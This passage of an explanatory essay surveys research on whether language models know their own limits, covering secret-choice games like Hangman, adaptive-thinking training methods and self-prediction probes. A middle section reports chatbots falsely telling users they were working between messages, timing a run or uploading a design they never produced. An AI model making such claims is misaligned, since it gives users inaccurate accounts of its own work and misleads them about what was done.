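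A model that mistakes the school method of addition for its own may misjudge its limits. The school method is serial, because the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones. The model's own method computes the sum's size and last digit in parallel, which takes less depth. If the model used the school method to estimate how many steps a sum requires, it would count steps it doesn't perform, and might conclude that it had to write out a sum it could answer directly.

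The case is still only one sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues found their method satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. They also worked with an imperfect copy of the model, although they checked the role of the addition table in the original. In a text where the entry for 6 + 9 helped the model complete a publication year, they replaced that entry with the one for 9 + 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

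The model's explanation was partly right, since it did look up 6 + 9. When people are asked "How did you get that?", they often give a method the listener can check, without trying to recall what they actually thought. The model may have been doing the same. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of circuits that track whether the model knows something, so a model could have some sense of its competence without insight into its methods.

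### Claims to have made a choice

Comparing a model's explanation with the computation behind it takes elaborate tools, but a model's claim to have made a secret choice is easier to check. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks a chatbot to pick rock, paper or scissors without revealing its choice. The chatbot replies that it has chosen. If it has, its probabilities should be concentrated on one of the three options when the user asks which it picked.

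Their argument that it hasn't is short. In a standard language model, the tokens so far completely determine the internal state:

state = f(token 1, token 2, ..., token t).

Randomness enters only when the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities, so two games with the same text have the same internal state. Someone who already has the text and the model can learn nothing more about the next token from the state, which means that the mutual information between state and output, given the text, is zero.

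Chat software caches a model's activations from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new one. The cache can't store a secret choice independently of the text, because the software computes everything in the cache from the text. If it deleted the cache and ran the same text through the model again, it would get the same activations, apart from rounding. Two games with the same text therefore have the same cache, so it can't hold "rock" in one and "paper" in the other.

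The model could have the same preference for rock in every game with that wording. Jahrens and Martinetz don't count this as a choice, because it is closer to a habit or personal bias. They also expect training to work against it, since a model that predicts what people in general would say has to spread its probability over all three options.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. When he instead wrote a particular secret choice into the context, the models gave that option about 99.9% of their probability, so they could retain a choice when the text contained one.

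Shkolnikov also had the software draw one of the options at random according to the model's probabilities, added the result to the conversation and asked the model for the reason behind the choice. The explanations fit whichever option had been drawn. Because the draw was random, the stated reason can't be why the model ended up with one option rather than another. This supports the sceptical view more directly than the addition case does, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of features.

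The same reasoning affects how to read an earlier experiment. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly select one of ten numbers as a target and answer yes/no questions about it. After each turn, they asked for the target in a copy of the conversation. GPT-4o named a different number from the turn before on 43% of turns, and changed at least once in every dialogue. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's internal target drifts. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no target to drift from, since the question adds tokens and produces a new state. His own models showed similar drift when they had no established choice, and almost none when the context contained one.

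### Hangman with no word

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. A reasoning model playing host can write a word in its hidden reasoning, but chat systems usually discard that reasoning after each turn, so the model no longer has the word when the first guess arrives. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do then.

A scripted player starts the game and guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into several copies. In one, the player asks the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, the player asks a yes-or-no question about whether the secret is a particular word. The five words tested are the one the model revealed and four others that fit the pattern and the guesses so far. To pass, the model must confirm the word it revealed and reject the other four.

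Baldelli and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Gives the secret away before the player asks for it |
| Over-confirmation | Confirms the revealed word and at least one other |
| State substitution | Denies the revealed word and confirms another |
| All denial | Rejects every word, including the one it revealed |

They ran the same test on a diagnosis game, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical trainee asks about symptoms. Each model played 50 games under each condition. In the basic condition, the model saw only the public conversation. In other conditions, it also kept all its hidden reasoning or had short private notes that a separate step rewrote after every turn. The table shows the percentage of games passed.

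| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hangman, public text only** | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| **Hangman, reasoning kept** | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| **Hangman, private notes** | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| **Diagnosis, public text only** | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| **Diagnosis, reasoning kept** | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| **Diagnosis, private notes** | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

An agent that randomly answered yes to each of the five questions with probability p would pass with probability p(1 - p)^4, which peaks at about 8% when p is 0.2. With 50 games per cell, the basic Hangman scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

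The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B usually denied every candidate. GPT-OSS-120B did the same in the diagnosis game, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. Qwen3-32B tended to reveal the illness. Notes can't prevent that, which may be why its diagnosis scores stayed low throughout. Four commercial-style memory systems, which retrieve earlier parts of the conversation, mostly didn't help because the secret had never appeared there. With Mem0, the clearest exception, GPT-OSS-120B passed 50% of the diagnosis games.

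### An agent that always picks the same word

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation can't guarantee that it will meet both requirements for playing such games properly. First, every reply must be the one the rules require for some fixed secret. Second, until the rules settle which secret it is, the conversation must also fit at least one other secret.

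Suppose the board shows three blanks followed by N, E and T, and the letters guessed so far fit both "planet" and "magnet". The player guesses P. The agent hosting the game must fill in the first blank if the secret is "planet" and say there is no P if it is "magnet". The agent sees the same text in both cases, so its reply has the same probabilities in both. To follow the rules in both cases, it would have to be certain to fill in the blank and also certain not to, which is impossible.

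An agent that always plays "planet" needs only the public text and its fixed rule. It always gives the reply the rules require for "planet", so it is consistent as Baldelli and colleagues define the term. The board also fits "magnet", so the secret is still open. The agent meets both conditions, so the theorem as they state it is false.

The proof has a gap where it assumes that the secret could have been "magnet", because this agent's secret is never "magnet". The definition requires an agent to be consistent with *some* fixed secret, but the proof requires one agent to be consistent with every possible secret in turn. The argument does show the narrower result that an agent restricted to the public text can't hold different secrets in two games with identical transcripts. Jahrens and Martinetz reached the same result with rock, paper, scissors.

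An agent could derive its word from the wording of the player's first message. Different players would then get different words, and none could work out the secret without running the agent. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out a fair game of Hangman without private memory, but only experiments can show whether models manage it.

Baldelli and colleagues counted the secrets that models revealed and found that the models had favourite words. GPT-OSS-120B had the strongest preference, for "planet", while GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python", Qwen3-32B "elephant" and Qwen3-235B "apple". If GPT-OSS-120B had based every reply on "planet", it would have passed nearly every game of Hangman, but with only the public text it passed 12%. To do better, it would have had to work out on each turn which word it would name, either in that turn's reasoning or by simulating itself within its layers, and then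 check the guessed letter against that word. Its strong preference for one disease, sarcoidosis, might explain why it passed 26% of diagnosis games, which is too high for guessing.

### Admitting a limit after ignoring it

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial chatbots, which ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three claimed to have chosen a word, drew the blanks and told the user whether it contained an A. Gemini displayed a summary of its reasoning, which gave the word as "galaxy" on the first turn and "jungle" on the second, when Gemini replied that there was no A.

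The user then asked whether the word appeared anywhere in the conversation, and all three models admitted that it didn't. GPT-5.1 correctly explained that it keeps no hidden value between messages, and that its claim to be thinking of a word had been "role-play, not an actual stored state". It also suggested writing the word into the conversation behind spoiler formatting, which would solve the problem.

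However, the user had strongly prompted this confession by asking the model to be completely honest and to admit that it didn't have the word if it couldn't see one. A model that agrees with whatever a user suggests would have given the same reply. A better test would put the same challenge to a model that does have a word in its private notes and see whether it still says it has one.

Even if GPT-5.1 would have given the right explanation without the hint, it hadn't acted on it a moment earlier. Perhaps the model has learned that chatbots store nothing between messages and repeats this when the conversation is about chatbots, but says what hosts usually say when asked to host a game. Or perhaps it was playing along from the start, and said "I'm thinking of a secret word" as part of a performance the user had asked for. In that case, the false claim isn't evidence of ignorance.

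Gemini's reply fits the first explanation better. Gemini wrote that it forgets anything it doesn't write down, but also offered to carry on with a word that it would now mentally "lock in". A model that understood and applied its own statement about forgetting could not have made the offer sincerely.

On either explanation, the model stated the limit correctly but didn't write the word down when it needed to. The same could happen with chain of thought. A model might correctly explain why long multiplication requires written steps, then answer the next problem without writing any and get it wrong.

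### Predicting behaviour without running it

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* that language models lack the means to find out what they would do. They contrast models with a universal Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that can read a description of any machine, including itself, and simulate it. A language model can't run itself on another prompt and look at the output, so it has to estimate.

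Fifteen models made three kinds of prediction. In the association test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it had to say which of several words it would have listed. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. In the restriction test, models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Most models usually erred by predicting a refusal and then answering.

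The difficulty test bears most directly on when a model needs to reason. Each model saw four exam questions with their answers and ranked them from easiest to hardest for itself. The true ranking put the questions the model got right ahead of those it got wrong, and ordered each group by how many tokens it used. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

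Ezra and colleagues conclude that models lack meaningful awareness of their own behaviour, but their results don't all support this equally. In the association test, most of the words presented had not appeared in the model's list, so a model that always answered no would have scored above 50%. Models did badly largely because they answered yes too often. Their lists may also vary from one run to the next, which would limit the score of even a model with perfect self-knowledge. All three tests counted a reply in the wrong format as an error, which could have lowered some scores, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 32% on the restriction test.

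The argument about self-execution also has a problem. If Binder and colleagues are right about self-simulation, a model can predict a one-word answer without running a second copy of itself. Binder and colleagues trained their models to make such predictions. Ezra and colleagues did not, so the low scores on their benchmark show what models do by default rather than what their layers contain.

For longer answers, a reasoning model can also write out an attempt at each question before ranking them, which comes close to running itself. In the difficulty test, the four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, against 68.7% for four comparable models without reasoning, although they used far more tokens. Either they didn't attempt the questions first, or doing so didn't help.

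Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to explain why. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions that they then answered correctly. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France and explained that errors in its training data might lead it to choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one about the exact value of the gravitational constant and explained that it would have to recall precise digits. Both explanations resemble common descriptions of language models' weaknesses, but neither was true of the model that gave it. No model wrote a question that exploited its real limits, such as one that gives a shuffled list and asks for the original order.

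### Promises to work in the background

An ordinary chat system runs no forward passes between its reply and the user's next message. Chatbots have nevertheless told users that they were working during that time. In TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, a journalist describes asking ChatGPT to turn nine photographed tables into a spreadsheet. It said that its next message would contain a download link. An hour later, it estimated that the work would take another two to three hours. The next day, it admitted that it can't continue a task once its message ends, but it also claimed that the journalist's question about timing had "paused the build", although no build had been running.

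A user of OpenAI's forum posted a longer conversation under the title *Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT?*. For about a day, GPT-4o said it was redesigning a picture of a food kiosk. It apologised for delays, blamed the difficulty of making the rotisserie look realistic and eventually announced it was uploading the finished design. Then it said it couldn't create or upload images. When the user asked at one point what time it was, GPT-4o replied that it had no clock and promised an update within two hours.

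OpenAI's voice mode made a similar claim about measuring time. Futurism's *Caught Out* describes a video in which a TikTok creator called Husk asks the voice mode to time his mile run, then tells it to stop seconds later. The voice mode reported a time of more than ten minutes and insisted that he was mistaken. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in April 2026 that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. According to Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026), he called this a "known issue" that would take about a year to fix.

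The sceptical view predicts these replies. A designer who takes on a job says the draft will be ready in two hours, and a running coach reads out a time. The chatbots said what people in those roles say, without doing the work or running a stopwatch. But people post such conversations because they went wrong, so the posts can't show how often chatbots make these mistakes.

The limit also depends more on the product than on the model. Some chatbots have an agent mode that keeps working after the user leaves, and there the same promise could be true. A model can't learn from old text which product it is running in, so its developer has to specify this, usually in the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation begins).

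Developers also use the system prompt to tell models when to write out their reasoning. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* quotes an Anthropic instruction for when someone asks Claude to count words, letters or characters. Claude must think step by step, number each item and answer only after it has finished counting. The rule is aimed at questions such as how many Rs are in "raspberry", which models have often got wrong by answering immediately.

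If Claude had reliably recognised that it couldn't count letters in a direct answer, Anthropic would have had little reason to write the instruction to count in writing. Claude may still have recognised this sometimes, because a company might add such an instruction to prevent a rare but embarrassing mistake. Claude can follow the instruction at the right moment without knowing why it needs to count in writing. Developers can also train the habit into the model and drop the instruction.

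## The view that training teaches models when to think, whatever they say about themselves

Another view is that a model's statements about its limits don't matter much, and that a model knows when to think if it reasons about the questions where reasoning helps and answers the others quickly. Developers can train this behaviour directly, by having the model try questions both ways and rewarding the choices that turn out well. This training changes the probability of one token at the start of the reply, so the model doesn't have to understand how its own layers work.

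This choice is easy to isolate in current reasoning models because they write their reasoning in a block between two markers before writing a reply for the user. A model that closes the block immediately is skipping the reasoning.

A model that skips its thinking block usually still shows some working. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, skip the block. It still wrote an average of 283 tokens on GSM8K's school maths problems, compared with 682 when it was free to think. On the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, the averages were 697 and 3,674. Most experiments in this area therefore train a choice between brief and long working. They test whether a model can learn when more reasoning helps, but not whether it can recognise what fits into a single forward pass.

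### Learning from paired attempts

AdaptThink, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and training makes the tokens in its high-scoring attempts more likely. Half the attempts at each question start with thinking and half skip it. Each attempt gets the score

score = δ × S + R - B,

where S is 1 if the model skipped thinking and 0 if it didn't, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and B is the original model's success rate on that question. Since B is the same in both modes, skipping scores better on average whenever

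P(right with thinking) - P(right without thinking) < δ.

The left side is the reasoning gain, measured against brief working instead of a direct answer. With δ set to 0.05, if a model solves a problem in 90% of its brief attempts and 93% of its long ones, training pushes it to skip the long reasoning. If the rates are 60% and 90%, training pushes it to think at length. Nobody has to label the problems as easy or hard, because the model's own results show how hard each one is.

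Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, use a slightly different reward: 1 for a right answer after brief working, 1 - γ for a right answer after long working, and -1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of success with brief working and q the chance with long working, the average rewards are 2p - 1 and (2 - γ)q - 1. Thinking pays when

q - p > γq/2.

When a model fails a question both with and without reasoning, AdaptThink still gives it a reward of δ for skipping the reasoning, while Thinkless gives -1 either way. In the earlier example of 100 questions, AdaptThink's reward favours reasoning about only the 25 questions where it helps. Thinkless's reward doesn't discourage reasoning about the 15 that the model can't solve in either mode.

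The results partly reflect this. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the Thinkless model used thinking on every problem and solved 27%. An AdaptThink model built from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base skipped thinking in 40% of its attempts and solved 31%. But the 7-billion-parameter AdaptThink model skipped thinking in only 6% of its attempts, although it got 44% of its answers wrong.

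### Training a single token

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, train only the model's choice between thinking at length and answering briefly. In their method, root-token policy optimization (RPO), one line break after the opening marker starts a long chain of thought. A double line break, which is a different token, leads to an immediate closing marker and a brief answer. The model's policy is therefore the probability it gives each of these two tokens.

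The researchers first fine-tune a model on its own correct answers in both modes, so that it can produce either. Then, for each training question, they generate 16 attempts, eight per mode, and count the right answers. Every attempt in a mode gets the same reward:

- long: C(long)
- brief: (1 + 1/16) × C(brief)

Here C is the number of right answers out of eight. They convert each reward into an advantage, which measures how it compares with the rewards for the same mode on the other questions in the batch:

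advantage = (reward - mean reward for that mode) / standard deviation for that mode.

Training then maximises the average of

advantage × log P(mode | question)

minus a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The rest of each attempt serves only to determine the reward. Since training adjusts one token instead of thousands, Kim and colleagues estimate that RPO needs about 2% of AdaptThink's training compute for a model with 8 billion parameters.

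Suppose the questions in a batch average four right answers with brief working and six with long working, both with a standard deviation of 2. On one question, brief working gets five right answers and long working gets six. Ignoring the extra sixteenth, brief working has an advantage of (5 - 4)/2 = 0.5 and long working has (6 - 6)/2 = 0. If the model was equally likely to choose either mode, the update favours brief working, even though long working produced one more right answer. When the two standard deviations are equal, as here, RPO in effect compares the gain from long working on a question with the average gain in the batch.

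The extra sixteenth, meant to favour brief answers, has no effect. It multiplies every brief reward in the batch, along with their mean and standard deviation, so it cancels out of the advantage. Any pressure towards brevity must come from the comparison with the batch average or from the choice of training questions.

The researchers drop questions that the model solves in fewer than a quarter of its long attempts, so the model also gets no practice at recognising questions it is unlikely to solve.

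The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Its last row is the same random-choice baseline as in the confidence experiments.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, never thinking** | 84.1% | 25.4% | 20.8% |
| **Accuracy, always thinking** | 96.6% | 74.4% | 64.8% |
| **Share thought about after RPO** | 25.0% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| **Accuracy after RPO** | 90.5% | 52.9% | 42.5% |
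| **Accuracy, same share at random** | 87.2% | 53.0% | 44.2% |

The trained choices of when to think beat random ones by about three points on MATH-500 but did no better than random on the two AIME sets. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used thinking on about 32% of MATH-500 problems and about 95% of AIME problems. Within each set, however, its accuracy was never more than a point above that of random choice, and on AIME 2025 it was five points below. LG's Exaone4-1.2B beat random choice by four to five points on all three sets. Some of that gain may come from better answers without thinking, since the fine-tuning stage alone raised the average accuracy of such answers from 37.6% to 43.5% in a second version of the model.

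Kim and colleagues also tried to count bad choices by rerunning failed MATH-500 problems in the other mode. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they report 4 problems where it wrongly skipped thinking, 77 where it wrongly thought, and none that it failed in both modes. These numbers can't be right as described. They equal the total number of wrong answers in each mode, so the model would have solved all 500 problems if it had always chosen the right mode. Always thinking solved 83.6%. The 77 probably include many problems that were too hard for the model in either mode.

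### Why a policy collapses into one mode

Without precautions, this kind of training often produces a model that always thinks or never does. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) calls this routing collapse. The choice depends on a single token, and the model learns only from the attempts it makes. If one mode earns a slightly higher reward, the model chooses it more often, and training reinforces it further. The model soon tries the other mode too rarely to learn where it would have been better.

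The usual training algorithm, GRPO, can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in score. It generates a group of attempts at one question and scores each against the group's average, typically dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts are right, six of them brief with a reward of 1 and two long with a reward of 0.9. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so each long attempt scores (0.9 - 0.975)/0.043, or about -1.7. Training then discourages the long attempts as if they were wrong. With a reward of 0.99 for the long attempts, the score would still be -1.7, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, identify this as one cause of collapse.

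Response length can also bias what a model learns about when to think. GRPO commonly divides the update for each attempt by its number of tokens, so the token that chooses whether to think gets a tenth as much weight in a 5,000-token attempt as in a 500-token one. Because attempts with thinking are longer, training reinforces successful thinking more slowly than successful skipping. When Fang and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, the number of long responses fell below ten within 120 training steps.

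Researchers have found several remedies. AdaptThink and RPO force an equal split between the modes during training. Thinkless weights the token that selects the mode separately, so its weight doesn't depend on the length of the response. Xu and colleagues add a small bonus for short correct answers only after GRPO has compared the attempts, so that the bonus doesn't lower the scores of long correct answers.

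Kassenaar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose among three modes, the shorter two limited to 1,024 and 3,000 tokens. Answers that came after the limit counted as wrong, which kept the model from using the shorter modes for long reasoning on hard problems. The researchers also forced some attempts into each mode early in training and nudged the model away from overused modes, and the model kept using all three. On MATH-500 it used 41% fewer tokens than before training, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

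An earlier two-mode version had failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and longer reasoning rarely corrected a failed attempt. In every configuration the policy collapsed to one mode within 30 to 50 steps, and the reward settings determined which one. The view predicts this result because the policy learns from differences between questions in how much reasoning helps, and on Countdown there were almost none.

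### Choices across levels of difficulty

MATH-500 comes with difficulty labels from 1 to 5, which researchers can compare with a model's choices. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward that depends on how often the original model solved each question. A right answer without thinking earns a full bonus. A right answer with thinking earns only the fraction

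exp(-a × T/t),

where T is the number of tokens in the response, t is the original model's average on that question, and a is 0.9 times its success rate. For a response of average length, the fraction is 0.41 if the original model always solved the question and 0.91 if it solved it one time in ten. Long reasoning is therefore costly on easy questions and nearly free on hard ones.

After training, the model thought in about 20% of its attempts at Level 1 problems, rising steadily to over 70% at Level 5. Kassenaar and colleagues' model showed a similar trend, although their reward contained no difficulty labels. Early in its training, the long mode was the most accurate, but by the end both shorter modes were more accurate because the model was using them for the easier problems.

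A model that thinks more as problems get harder may still think where it doesn't help. Shim and colleagues' model thought about every AIME problem, but on the 2025 set it got a right answer within three attempts on only 40% of them. As with Thinkless, only right answers earn the bonus, so training didn't reward the model for giving up quickly on the rest.

Their comparison with a version that always thinks also suggests that letting the model choose when to think mainly saves tokens. The always-thinking version solved slightly more problems on both AIME 2024 and GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems. Letting the model choose cut the average response on GSM-Plus from 1,652 tokens to 1,052.

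### Comparing ways to switch

Most of these studies use different models and tests, so their savings are hard to compare. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) tests several strategies on six models, with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and five sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. In prompting, an instruction tells the model to judge each problem and think as much as it needs. In routing, the model labels the problem's difficulty in a separate step, and the software then sets the mode. In speculative switching, the model starts without thinking and switches to thinking when it shows signs of uncertainty. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B without extra training.

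| Strategy | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always think | 40.9% | 16,400 |
| Never think | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| Prompting | 47.6% | 12,400 |
| Routing | 44.1% | 14,300 |
| Speculative switching | 45.8% | 21,200 |

Prompting beat routing on five of the six models. That fits the idea that models judge difficulty better while answering than when they must state it first, although the prompted model could also adjust its reasoning as it went. No strategy was best for every model. The 2-billion-parameter model did best when it never thought, and a 36-billion-parameter model did best when it always did.

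Ning and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on mathematics problems. With routing, the trained model used 65% fewer tokens than the untrained version, and accuracy changed by only a point or two. They also tested existing routing methods, including AdaptThink, and found that these methods saved 18 to 21% of tokens compared with constant thinking. Zhang and colleagues had reported a 40% saving for their own 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone.

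### How commercial models decide

Model developers now build this choice into their products. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for software developers, Claude decides whether and how much to think based on the complexity of each request. Software developers can influence this with an effort setting. At the two highest levels Claude always thinks, at the default level it almost always does, and at the two lowest it may skip thinking on simple requests. AWS, which offers Claude through its cloud service, says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview accept only this adaptive mode and reject requests that set a fixed thinking budget.

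The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model thinks before answering. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to encourage thinking, or telling the model to answer directly to suppress it. It warns that the effect can depend on exact phrasing and advises developers to measure results on their own tasks.

The guide gives no figures for how often Claude thinks unnecessarily or skips thinking it needed. Claude seldom skips thinking at the default setting, so the second error should be rare there, and good answers are little evidence of how well it recognizes which questions need thinking. A fair test would use the lower settings and run each request with and without thinking. Kim and colleagues describe the routing in both GPT-5 and Claude as a black box, which is one reason the detailed evidence comes from small open models.

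### Reasoning gain or surface cues

AdaptThink's 7-billion-parameter model provides some of the best evidence that a trained model decides when to think based on how much thinking helps. The table compares how much thinking helped before training with how often the model skipped it afterwards.

| | Gain from thinking before training | Thinking skipped after training |
|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 2.8 points | 99.6% |
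| **MATH-500** | 9.6 points | 76.6% |
| **MMLU** | 12.2 points | 16.4% |
| **AIME 2024** | 29.3 points | 6.3% |

The model skipped thinking more often on exams where thinking had helped less. This held even on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, although the model had trained only on mathematics. But a model could produce the same pattern by recognising whether it was given school word problems, multiple-choice questions or competition problems, and learning how often to think for each type without distinguishing the questions within it. The RPO results suggest this, since Qwen3-1.7B separated the collections well but did little or no better than random choice within them.

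Overall accuracy can't show whether training taught a model when to think, because training also improves the answers themselves. The AdaptThink model skipped thinking on nearly all of GSM8K and scored 91.0%, compared with 85.1% for the original model without thinking. Since the trained model almost never chose to think, better choices about when to think can't explain the improvement. A convincing test would run the trained model several times on each question, both with and without thinking, and check whether, among questions of the same type, it chooses to think more often on those where thinking improves its accuracy more.

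The training also transfers unevenly beyond mathematics. On programming problems and graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B with RPO averaged 45.4% accuracy and used thinking on about 61% of the questions. Choosing the same share of questions at random would have given about 46.7%. Exaone4-1.2B also scored close to what random choice would give. Kim and colleagues say that the best rule for when to think differs between datasets, and that users may need to readjust the threshold for each.

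A model that learned from mathematics to think whenever a problem looks technical could lose accuracy on programming. In HRBench, thinking raised Qwen3.5-9B's average on mathematics by about seven points, but it lowered the share of problems the model solved from 35.9% to 21.6% on one programming set and from 32.8% to 23.5% on another.

Developers can instead train a model to choose when to think on the tasks they care about. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at PayPal in *Ada-RS* with Qwen3-8B, which had to choose the right software tool for requests from simulated online shoppers. Their model thought in about 6% of cases and chose the right tool 89% of the time. A variant trained without a term that keeps the model close to good example responses went back to thinking every time and chose the right tool only 64% of the time. Because the successful model thought so rarely, it may mostly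 have learned to answer this kind of request directly. Ge and colleagues report how often it thought, which doesn't show whether it did so on the requests that needed it.

### Whether a trained habit is knowledge

Such a policy arguably counts as knowledge because it depends on the model's own abilities and applies to new questions. Training rewards a choice according to what the model being trained can do, so two models can learn to treat the same question differently. It doesn't matter that the model can't state its rule, since people often can't explain such choices either.

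The argument against saying that the model knows its limits is that the training procedure measured them. It ran each question with and without chain of thought, compared the results and stored a summary in the model's parameters. The model may only be matching a new question to questions on which thinking used to help. It would then have a record of its past limits, which could go out of date.

Something similar can happen during training. Fang and colleagues found that if the model learned to choose the mode token too quickly, it assigned questions to long reasoning based on its early failures, before its brief answers had time to improve. They compare the result to a simple classifier of the model's initial accuracy.

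The two interpretations predict different behaviour when a model's abilities change. Researchers could teach a trained model to solve one type of problem briefly, without further training on when to think. If the model then began to skip thinking on those problems, its choices would depend on some current information about its abilities. If it kept thinking about them, its choices would be a habit left over from training. Binder and colleagues used this kind of test on models' predictions of their own answers, and it would work equally well on models' choices about when to think.

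## Whether forecasts track the model's own limits or the general difficulty of a question

A model can forecast its own performance accurately without having any information about itself. Suppose a model gives itself a 95% chance of naming the capital of France and a 2% chance of multiplying two seven-digit numbers without writing out any steps, and both forecasts prove accurate. The model may have detected that it could reach the first answer within its layers but not the second. But another language model, or a person who had read a little about language models, could have made the same forecasts.

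The two explanations predict different forecasts on questions where a model performs differently from most others, such as when it doesn't know a fact that most models know. A model that judges only general difficulty will be wrong about those questions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, describes some studies that find signs of such monitoring and others that conclude models are still far from making effective confidence judgements.

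### Comparing a model with an outsider

Privileged access is information about a model's internal state that the model has and an outside observer doesn't. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard test for it, which Binder and colleagues used, in which a model and an outsider learn to predict the model's behaviour from the same examples. Because both have the same examples, if the model predicts itself better, that suggests it is using information the outsider can't see. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access should predict itself better than the outsider does in this kind of test.

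Results conflict on whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted properties of their own short answers better than an outside predictor did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how they would respond if a prompt were different, but an outside predictor did as well as each model.

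In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast the correctness of its own answers better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B to forecast, from the question alone, whether it would answer questions from the MMLU exam correctly, and its forecasts were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to forecast whether Llama would answer correctly, was right 78.2% of the time. The two models were also about equally good at forecasting whether Qwen would answer correctly. The researchers conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness.

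These accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama got 78.3% of the MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have scored about as well as either model's forecasts. The figures therefore can't show much about which model has more relevant knowledge. However, the same pattern did appear with other models and without training.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, give another reason the test can miss privileged access. They used probes to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer questions correctly. Some probes read the activations of the model that would answer, and others read those of a different model given the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics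 problems, so a probe that accurately predicts whether Llama will succeed will usually be right about Gemma too.

The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but on mathematics they gave no advantage.

The factual advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, meaning it closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger Qwen model, Gemma's advantage on the trivia questions in TriviaQA averaged 0.034 across layers, a rise from about 0.50 to 0.53 on the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is chance. At the best layer, the advantage was 0.081.

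The selection of questions also handicaps the outside probe. If the probe has learned to detect signs that Llama will succeed, those signs mislead it on every question where Gemma does the opposite. This may explain some of the measured advantage. But it can happen only if Llama's activations contain something specific to Llama's success, so the result is still evidence for some model-specific information about facts.

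The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew from there, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving memories. A model's memories depend on its own training, whereas much of the difficulty of a mathematics problem is visible in the problem. A question like the one about Haryana involves both kinds of difficulty, since any reader can count its steps, but whether the model can recall the last letter of Chandigarh partway through a forward pass depends only on its own parameters.

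### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

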